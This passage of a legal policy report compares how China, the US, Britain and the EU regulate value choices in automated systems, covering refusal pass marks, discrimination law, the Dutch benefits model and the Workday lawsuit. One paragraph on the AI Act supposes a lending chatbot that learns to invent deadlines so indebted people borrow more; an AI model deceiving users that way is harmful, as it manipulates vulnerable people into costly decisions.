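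The critics have a good case on procedure. They also have some evidence that the original score worked, since *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in early analyses. It is much less certain how many patients the new weights will harm, partly because the Board acted before anyone had modelled them properly. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that comments closed on 3 July. The change lapses in May 2027 unless the Board adopts it permanently.

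People had bypassed the computer's ranked list of patients, and the Board responded by changing the values behind it. Nobody in this dispute claimed that the computer had ranked patients wrongly.

### China: core socialist values as an examination

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve, including democracy, equality, patriotism and friendliness. A designer could use these words to build the kind of value taxonomy that Osman and d'Inverno propose, but the Chinese technical standard lists what to exclude instead. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate the values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the "national image", ethnic hatred, pornography and "false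 and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discriminatory content. The other fourteen concern such things as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in medical services.

The drafters describe the standard, which took effect in November 2025, as a safety baseline mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing that providers of these services must make with the authorities. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* similarly describes an earlier draft as practical detail for the binding Measures.

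A provider may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The finished model then has to pass three tests.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

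The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 will have about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same gap. If a bank of 500 contains the minimum of 20 such questions, a sample of 300 will have about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would still have a refusal rate of 96%. An official who reviews the filing may be stricter than the pass marks require.

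The standard's main legal weakness is that providers write their own question banks, refresh them every month, and set their own criteria for recognising a bad answer. "Harming the national image" could cover a false rumour or an accurate report of a famine, and the standard does not distinguish them. International human rights law accepts limits on expression only if they are clear and necessary, and critics can fairly say that this one is neither. A provider that fears the regulator will also tend to block too much. Defenders can answer that every country forbids some content, and that few governments publish a pass mark. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

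### United States: neutrality as a term of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which governs only what the government buys. Federal agencies may buy a language model only if it follows two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate and objective answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires a nonpartisan tool and forbids developers from intentionally encoding ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

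In December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. The vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased answers. An agency may ask for more, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, the results of bias tests, or changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, but it should avoid asking for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract for default. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on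 to its own contracting staff.

The guidance contains no set of questions and no pass mark. It mentions one possible method, giving a model pairs of prompts on political topics and comparing the answers. Two agencies could test the same model this way and disagree about whether it is neutral. The exception for visible judgments is also unclear. A developer that publishes its model's values, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, might argue that users can readily see them.

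An obvious objection to the order is that it takes a side itself. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological bias. Supporters reply that some models had sacrificed accuracy to such aims, for example by changing the race of historical figures in pictures. That complaint is fair, but it is about accuracy, which the first principle already covers. The two principles can also conflict, because an accurate answer to a question such as whether human activity is warming the climate will please one party more than the other.

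Constitutional lawyers also disagree about what conditions a government may set as a buyer. A government may choose what it buys, and no developer has a right to sell to it. But developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition in a federal contract can change the answers that private users get. The guidance does not bind national security systems, the area of Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it there too.

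### Great Britain: as good as a careful driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the phrase comes from the law on human driving. In a dangerous driving trial, the court considers how far the driving fell below that standard.

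The Department for Transport published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows, and lists ten principles. Vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, behave predictably, and take care around cyclists, children and disabled people. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Under the Act, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a type of vehicle may drive itself. This is weaker than a duty to refuse any vehicle that breaches one. The secretary must also report every year on how the vehicles perform.

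Some respondents had asked for a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department decided against one. Self-driving vehicles have not driven enough in Britain to provide the statistics, accident rates differ between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are in use. An examiner can test behaviour beforehand, as in a driving test. Relying on such tests instead of a number is reasonable for a first authorisation, but will be less so once fleets have driven many millions of miles, as they already have in the United States. The department cites research from there by the operator Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

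Others thought the standard too low. The department answers that careful and competent drivers are better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. People in its public workshops accepted the benchmark more readily once they knew this, though many still found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

The draft gives little guidance for the German shuttle. A careful human driver would probably just brake, and no court would expect that driver to compare risks of death in half a second. The engineers have months to decide, so the comparison with a human driver fits them poorly. Under the sixth principle, a vehicle should minimise potential harm without disproportionately raising the risk to any group. A fleet that cut deaths from 100 to 60 while deaths among cyclists rose from 10 to 15 would probably breach this principle. The draft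 does not define "disproportionate". Unlike Section 1e, it also does not forbid engineers to weight lives by personal characteristics, which leaves that question to discrimination law.

### Precision, legitimacy and revision

The lung score is the only one of these rules that lets an outsider with the data recompute a decision. Its weight of 23.6111 is less precise than the four decimal places suggest, because it is what remained of 25 after the Board took five points for efficiency. But a doctor can see that the urgency weight fell and argue about how this affects patients. An American vendor whose model an agency calls biased has nothing comparable to check. China's standard sets exact pass marks but largely leaves providers to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Germany's rule is clear in the easy case, where a vehicle must choose between hitting a person and hitting a parked car, but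 unclear when there are people on both sides.

Germany has the strongest claim to legitimacy, since a public commission reasoned about the question and an elected parliament then voted on the rule. The British Parliament also voted, but only on a phrase, and most of the value choices are in a statement that the department drafts. The lung network consulted the people affected more closely than any of the others when it first set its weights, which is partly why those people objected so strongly when the Board changed the weights without asking them. An elected president issued the American order, but Congress did not vote on it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, which regulates their own services. Their involvement probably made the standard more practical, but it does not replace consulting users.

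Rules that can be changed quickly can also be changed badly. The Board reweighted the lung score in a two-hour video meeting with several other items on the agenda, whereas changing Section 1e requires an Act of Parliament. That would take much longer, but manufacturers can plan around the rule, and old people at bus stops do not depend on one committee's decision. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a new president could revoke the order in a day. The Chinese question banks change every month without any public decision. In Britain the transport secretary can tighten the principles as evidence comes in without another vote in Parliament, because the Act already allows a standard above that of careful and competent drivers.

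## Which value choices does the law forbid?

Discrimination law is the broadest limit on the values a system may act on, because it binds schools, ministries, employers and software companies. It protects people from being treated worse because of certain characteristics, such as ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability or age. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in work, education, housing and welfare, but covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. Many member states go further. The EU's AI Act also bans a short list of practices, whatever the justification.

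### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination in EU law means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A points table that deducts two points from Muslim applicants does this, as does the ethnic criterion that Arias and colleagues' program rejected. Good intentions are no defence, and the exceptions are few and narrow for every protected characteristic but age.

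The law can forbid treating groups differently even when the prediction behind it is accurate. Insurers used to charge young women less than young men for car insurance because women had fewer accidents, and EU law permitted this if the statistics supported it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that permission in the Test-Achats case of 2011.

Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Greece once required police recruits of both sexes to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court of Justice pointed out in 2017 that Greece could test recruits' fitness instead. A lawyer can often find direct discrimination by reading a system's criteria, but indirect discrimination shows up only in the results, so a system with published, innocent-looking weights may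 still be unlawful.

American lawyers call the two kinds disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment usually depends on the employer's motive, whereas direct discrimination in Europe does not. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

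A disparate-impact claim has three steps, which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm to the group and that the employer refuses to adopt.

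### The proportionality test and the sibling rule

In Europe, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group has to pass the proportionality test. Madrid's school admission points for siblings are a good example to test, since newly arrived families rarely have a child at the school already.

Suppose 100 children apply for 50 places at a school, and 20 of them come from recently arrived families of one ethnic minority. Thirty applicants have a sibling at the school, and only one of those 30 is a newcomer. If the school admits siblings first and fills the other 20 places by lottery, about 32% of the newcomers and 54% of the other children will get a place on average. If it filled all 50 places by lottery, both figures would be 50%.

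EU law does not protect people from discrimination just for being newcomers. In the Jyske Finans case of 2017, a Danish lender demanded extra identification from people born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination, because the rule did not single out any particular ethnic group for a disadvantage. The newcomers in the invented example have a case only because they belong to one minority. Spanish law may protect newcomers more broadly, since Article 84 also forbids discrimination based on any other personal or social circumstance.

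A judge would first ask whether the rule has a legitimate aim. Sparing parents from having to be at two schools at nine o'clock is such an aim. The regional government's stated aim, freedom of choice, supports the rule less strongly, because newcomers also want to choose.

The rule must also serve that aim. Giving 15 points for one sibling clearly does, provided that the sibling will still be at the school in September. It is harder to see what another 15 points for a second sibling achieve, because the family already makes the journey for the first.

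The rule must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful rule would work as well. Using siblings only as a tie-breaker would help newcomers but split up more families, so it is not an equally good alternative. Giving every family with a child at the school the same 15 points might be one. Coordinating opening hours between neighbouring schools might also be one, if the schools are close enough together.

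Finally, the harm must not be excessive in relation to the benefit, even if no better rule exists. If the newcomers who lose out get places at an equally good school two streets away, the sibling rule does them little harm, but if they all end up in one poor school on the edge of town, the rule helps to segregate the city's children.

The basic priority for siblings would probably pass. The extra points for a second sibling are more doubtful, and the four points for a family connection with the school are the most likely to fail, because a father has no practical need for his child to attend his old school. A program could help with the second and third steps by simulating other points tables, but the last step requires someone to decide how many split families count as much as one segregated child.

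In the United States, the newcomers would have almost no case. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded schools. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

### Why "be fair" is not an instruction

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to an employer's training programme, and 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. A perfect selector, which admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, has selection rates of 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.5. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

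The employer has 90 places, and could fill them in other ways.

| Method | Admitted from A and B | Ratio of selection rates | Qualified applicants who get in, A and B | Admitted applicants who are qualified, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 60 and 30 | 0.5 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Just meeting four fifths | 50 and 40 | 0.8 | 83% and 100% | 100% and 75% |
| Equal numbers, best first | 45 and 45 | 1.0 | 75% and 100% | 100% and 67% |
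| Equal numbers, by lottery | 45 and 45 | 1.0 | 45% and 45% | 60% and 30% |

Admitting the best 45 from each group means refusing 15 qualified people from A and admitting 15 unqualified people from B. The lottery treats qualified people in both groups alike, but gives about half the places to unqualified people. Every method except the second, which is a compromise, is fair by at least one measure in the table. The conflicts get worse when selectors make mistakes, as real ones do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that if two groups differ in how many members are qualified, an imperfect selector cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable acceptances in the two groups.

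The perfect selector is lawful in both Europe and the United States, despite its ratio. The disparity obliges the employer to justify its criterion, but choosing people who can do the work is a good justification, and no alternative is equally effective. If "qualified" instead means holding a diploma that has little to do with the work, the employer is in the same position as Duke Power, however accurately its software recognises diplomas.

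Admitting 45 people from each group is unlawful in both the EU and the United States, at least if ethnicity decides who gets in. The 15 rejected people from A would have been admitted if they had belonged to B. In Abrahamsson (2000), the EU Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. Here, the 15 places go to people who are not even qualified. In the United States, the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

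The method that just meets the four-fifths guideline fails for the same reason. An engineer could easily enter 0.8 as a constraint and have the software satisfy it with the least loss in performance. That would be disparate treatment, even though it was done to avoid evidence of disparate impact.

### Using a protected characteristic to correct a disparity

Using group membership to test a system's results is legally safer than using it to decide individual cases. The employer may need group membership data to discover the ratio of 0.5. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

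If the test reveals a disparity, the employer can look for a different criterion and apply it to everybody, but the timing matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that to do this, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that New Haven had none. But the Court allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter, and regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who compares several hiring models and picks the one with the smallest disparity would be safe under the Court's view but might not be under the Office's.

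The law allows more choice when there are more qualified people than places. Suppose the same employer has only 60 places for its 90 qualified applicants, all equally good. EU law allows the employer to break such a tie in favour of the under-represented group, if national law provides for it and the employer considers each candidate's individual circumstances. The leading cases concern women in public jobs. An American employer would have to rely on *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have weakened both cases so much that employers can no longer rely on them.

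Disability is different, because equal treatment often requires taking it into account. An employer that screens applicants with a timed online test may have to give a candidate with impaired vision more time. The seven points Madrid gives for disability are also lawful.

### Whether equality law can be reduced to a metric

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that no single measure can capture EU equality law. The paper examines the Court of Justice's decisions and finds that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, whether to compare them across a firm, a city or a whole country, how large a disparity must be, and what evidence proves it. The Court has never set a fixed threshold, and Wachter and colleagues value this flexibility because what counts as unfair depends on the setting and changes over time. A developer who builds in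 one fairness measure therefore decides questions that the law leaves to judges.

The problem with this argument is that developers have to build a system before any judge reviews it. If the law doesn't set a number, the developer will choose one, probably without telling anyone. Deciding case by case also helps only people who sue, and few rejected applicants know that a program disadvantaged their group. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) add in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to prove with algorithms than with human decision-makers, since an investigator can rerun a program with different inputs. Proving discrimination this way requires exact measures.

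Wachter and colleagues partly accept this, since they propose conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence for courts. This measure compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted. With the perfect selector, group B makes up 64% of the rejected and 33% of the accepted, which looks bad. The measure then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. If that respect is being qualified, the disparity disappears, because the selector accepts everyone who is qualified and rejects everyone who is not. Whether being "qualified" in the employer's sense is a legitimate respect is again a legal question, which cannot be settled by the formula. Metrics seem indispensable as evidence, but they are a poor substitute for that judgment.

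### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong. The model learned from past applications and scored new ones, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The authority removed this indicator only in 2018.

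A mistake could ruin a family, because the authority often stopped payments during an investigation and for years demanded the whole benefit back over small errors or missing paperwork. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021, it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data. Foreign parents who live lawfully in the Netherlands can claim the benefit, so the tax authority needed to know their residence status to check eligibility. The nationality indicator grouped these lawful residents with people who had no right to claim.

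The case was decided under data protection law partly because the EU's directive on ethnic discrimination does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. The model was only one cause of the disaster. The all-or-nothing repayment rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random, although the burden would then have fallen on Dutch and foreign parents alike.

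### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

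Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. In July 2024 the judge held that he could, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software rejected or recommended candidates for them. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims in June 2026.

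More than 15,000 people have joined a group suing Workday over its AI hiring software. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse the nationwide classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. The dispute concerns three features, which compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures these features, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined.

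Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost every employer rejects some people, and the relevant measure is how often it rejects older ones. The plaintiffs have trouble showing that too, because the data they obtained from Workday does not include age, so their expert did not analyse it. A system that never records a protected characteristic cannot use it directly, but the missing data also makes indirect discrimination much harder to prove.

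No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

### US federal policy and Colorado's law

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told them to give such cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional and that the statute forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". On this reading, an employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, and the applicant must prove both that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally good alternative exists.

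The opinion rests on a real problem that New Haven faced. An employer that fears liability for unequal results has a reason to adjust them by race. But the Office of Legal Counsel presumes that high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs*. The Office answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

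The opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law claims also survive. The opinion affects Mobley's age claim less than most, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination aside. However, two federal appeals courts outside California have held that job applicants cannot sue over age-based disparate impact, which weakens his claim.

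Other agencies have followed. The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July, National Law Review reports, although J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* notes that this does not reverse *Weber* and *Johnson*. The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations at the end of July (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). By August the Federal Trade Commission had also abandoned disparate-impact cases, saying that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths guideline, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

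Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of important decision systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which applies from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The new law relies more on procedure, such as meaningful human review. The repeal removes the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but ordinary discrimination law still prohibits discriminatory hiring models.

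Even the new law may have little effect at first. Enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the old law in April, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this promise does not bind the attorney general and that nobody has defined those words.

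### Aims that the AI Act forbids

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the nine practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Most involve a particular technique, kind of data or output, such as scraping faces from the internet, recognising emotions at work or, from December 2026, generating sexual images of people without their consent. Three come closer to forbidding a purpose: harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and social scoring. A company that breaks a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

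The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies even without such a technique, where a system distorts the behaviour of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

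Suppose a lender tells its chatbot to maximise new loans, and the chatbot learns that people in debt borrow more if it invents a deadline. The lender has probably broken both bans, even though nobody chose deception as a value, because the effect is enough. A health app that makes its users feel guilty about skipping a run probably doesn't break them, since going for a run rarely causes significant harm. An honest argument doesn't break them either, even if it persuades almost everyone.

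Social scoring means rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act forbids it if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The single parents in Barcelona who use uHelp may therefore score one another on how well they return favours and give freeloaders lower priority for babysitting. If their association passed the scores to a landlord who turned down tenants with low ones, the Act would forbid that use because the setting is unrelated, even if the landlord could show that people who return favours also pay their rent.

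One example in the Commission's February 2025 guidelines resembles the Dutch case. In it, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. An agency that used relevant, lawfully collected data for the same purpose would not break the ban, but it would still have to comply with discrimination law.

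## What must builders and users do before such a system is used?

Much of the AI Act consists of duties that companies and public bodies must fulfil before they use certain kinds of AI. The Act bans few value choices outright. The main duties start in December 2027, and they fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. If a software company sold the Madrid region a program for allocating school places, the company would be the provider and the region the deployer. If the region's own staff wrote the program, the region would be both.

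### Whether a value-aware system counts as AI

The Act applies only to an "AI system", meaning a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep learning after its release, but it doesn't have to. The word "infers" is hard to interpret. Under Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, inference includes machine learning and logic-based methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded, but it excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined solely by people.

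The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to clarify which software the AI Act covers. They exclude software that sorts or filters a database by fixed criteria, but include early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors supplied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

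Raíces, Madrid's existing software, is almost certainly outside the AI Act because people wrote every rule it follows and it only sorts and assigns. The program by Arias and colleagues is probably covered. People wrote all its rules too, but it reasons from them to a conclusion and a justification. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, supports this reading. It introduced codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, including one for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". An allocator that learns its weights from past admissions is covered because it uses machine learning.

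Even these answers are less certain than they seem. The guidelines list sorting and matching among the operations a logic-based system can reason with, but also give sorting as an example of basic data processing. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples. The guidelines also exclude some uses of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for finding the weights that best predict a yes-or-no outcome. An engineer might well use it to learn admission weights. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression is still covered by the Act when it helps make decisions about people. This seems right, because the guidelines exclude systems that only speed up a computation, and a program that learns how much weight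 to give a sibling does more than that.

A region could not avoid the Act by copying the learned weights into a spreadsheet. Under the guidelines, software counts as basic data processing only if it involved no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, including development. Two spreadsheets with identical weights can therefore have different legal status, depending on how the weights were produced.

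There is some reason to leave a hand-written table outside the Act, because parents can read it and a public body had to adopt it. But it can disadvantage newcomers just as much as a learned one. The Italian software that sent teachers to distant provinces might also have been outside the Act, although nobody could explain its results. People affected by software outside the Act have to rely on administrative and discrimination law.

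### Which uses are high-risk

Builders and users of most AI systems have few or no duties under the Act. The heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas. The European Commission gives access to education, hiring and credit scoring as examples. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices.

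| System | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| School allocator that learns its weights | High-risk, because Annex III lists school admission |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk, because Annex III lists hiring |
| Model that scores benefit claims, as in the Dutch case | High-risk if it evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits |
| Tool that tells doctors which values a treatment promotes | Probably high-risk as a medical device |
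| uHelp, the app for exchanging favours | Not on the list |
| Driverless shuttle | Mostly left to EU vehicle law, which must take up similar requirements later |
| General-purpose chatbot | Not high-risk in itself, though separate rules cover the underlying model |

A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as checking whether application forms are complete, and poses no significant risk. But a system that profiles people is never exempt, so an allocator that scores families by their circumstances would not qualify.

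The duties of builders and users depend on what a system is for, not on whether it represents values. If a program with a complete value taxonomy and a neural network whose reasons nobody can state are both used to rank children, their builders and users have the same duties.

### What the provider must produce

For most uses in Annex III, including school admission, the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers it in an EU database. No outside body has to examine the system's values first. The table shows what a value engineer would have to prepare for a school allocator.

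| Duty | What the engineer would produce | What the Act does not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A list of groups that each weight could harm, tests of those effects, and limits set before testing | Any particular limit |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The origin of the data, what they supposedly measure, and checks for bias | Proof that past decisions reflected the right values |
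| Technical documentation (Article 11) | What the program optimises, how much each factor matters, and why | Publication of the weights |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of events, such as a change of weights | A record of how each value affected each decision |
| Instructions (Article 13) | The system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | A statement of the values behind it |
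| Human oversight (Article 14) | Controls that let a trained official understand, reject or stop the output | An official with power to change the weights |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures and a list of who is responsible for what | A public body's approval of the values |

The documentation duty comes closest to requiring providers to set out a value system. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its parameters, and its main design choices with the reasons for them. A taxonomy like Osman and d'Inverno's would supply much of this because it already records each value's meaning and importance. A company whose language model ranks applicants could describe the model's goal but would struggle to state how much weight the model gives each value. Authorities can demand the documentation for ten years,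 but this duty gives families no right to it.

The Act does not require the file to show that whoever set the weights had the legal power to set them. The European Commission explains that providers can choose their own form of internal governance, as long as they have a framework that makes management and staff accountable for the quality system. A provider could name the engineer who chose 15 points for a sibling and fully meet this duty. A Spanish or Italian court would still ask whether the education authority had made that choice.

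Article 10 is stricter about values learned from data than about values written by hand. A company that trains its allocator on ten years of admissions must examine whether those decisions were biased and state what it assumes they measure. These steps are useful because a school that admitted few poor children may have had few poor applicants. If a company writes the weights by hand into a logic-based program, the article covers only its testing data. Even good data doesn't guarantee that a program has learned the right values, because different weights can fit the same accurate records equally well.

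Human oversight is also of limited use for questions of value. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. An official can correct mistakes in applying the weights, such as one caused by a wrong address. But if the official thinks the table treats poor families unfairly and moves one child up, another child loses a place under rules that the authority lawfully adopted. An official who disagrees with the weights has to get the authority to change them.

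### Which risks are acceptable

The largest value judgement is in Article 9. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify how to measure acceptability or who decides. It also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose", but specifies none.

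In the earlier example, an invented school has 50 places for 100 applicants. Thirty children have a sibling, but only one of the 20 newcomers does. The provider could offer three rules.

| Rule | Newcomers admitted | Other children admitted | Siblings turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All siblings first, then a lottery | 32% | 54% | 0 |
| Half the siblings first, then a lottery for everyone else | 43% | 52% | About 9 |
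| A lottery for all places | 50% | 50% | 15 |

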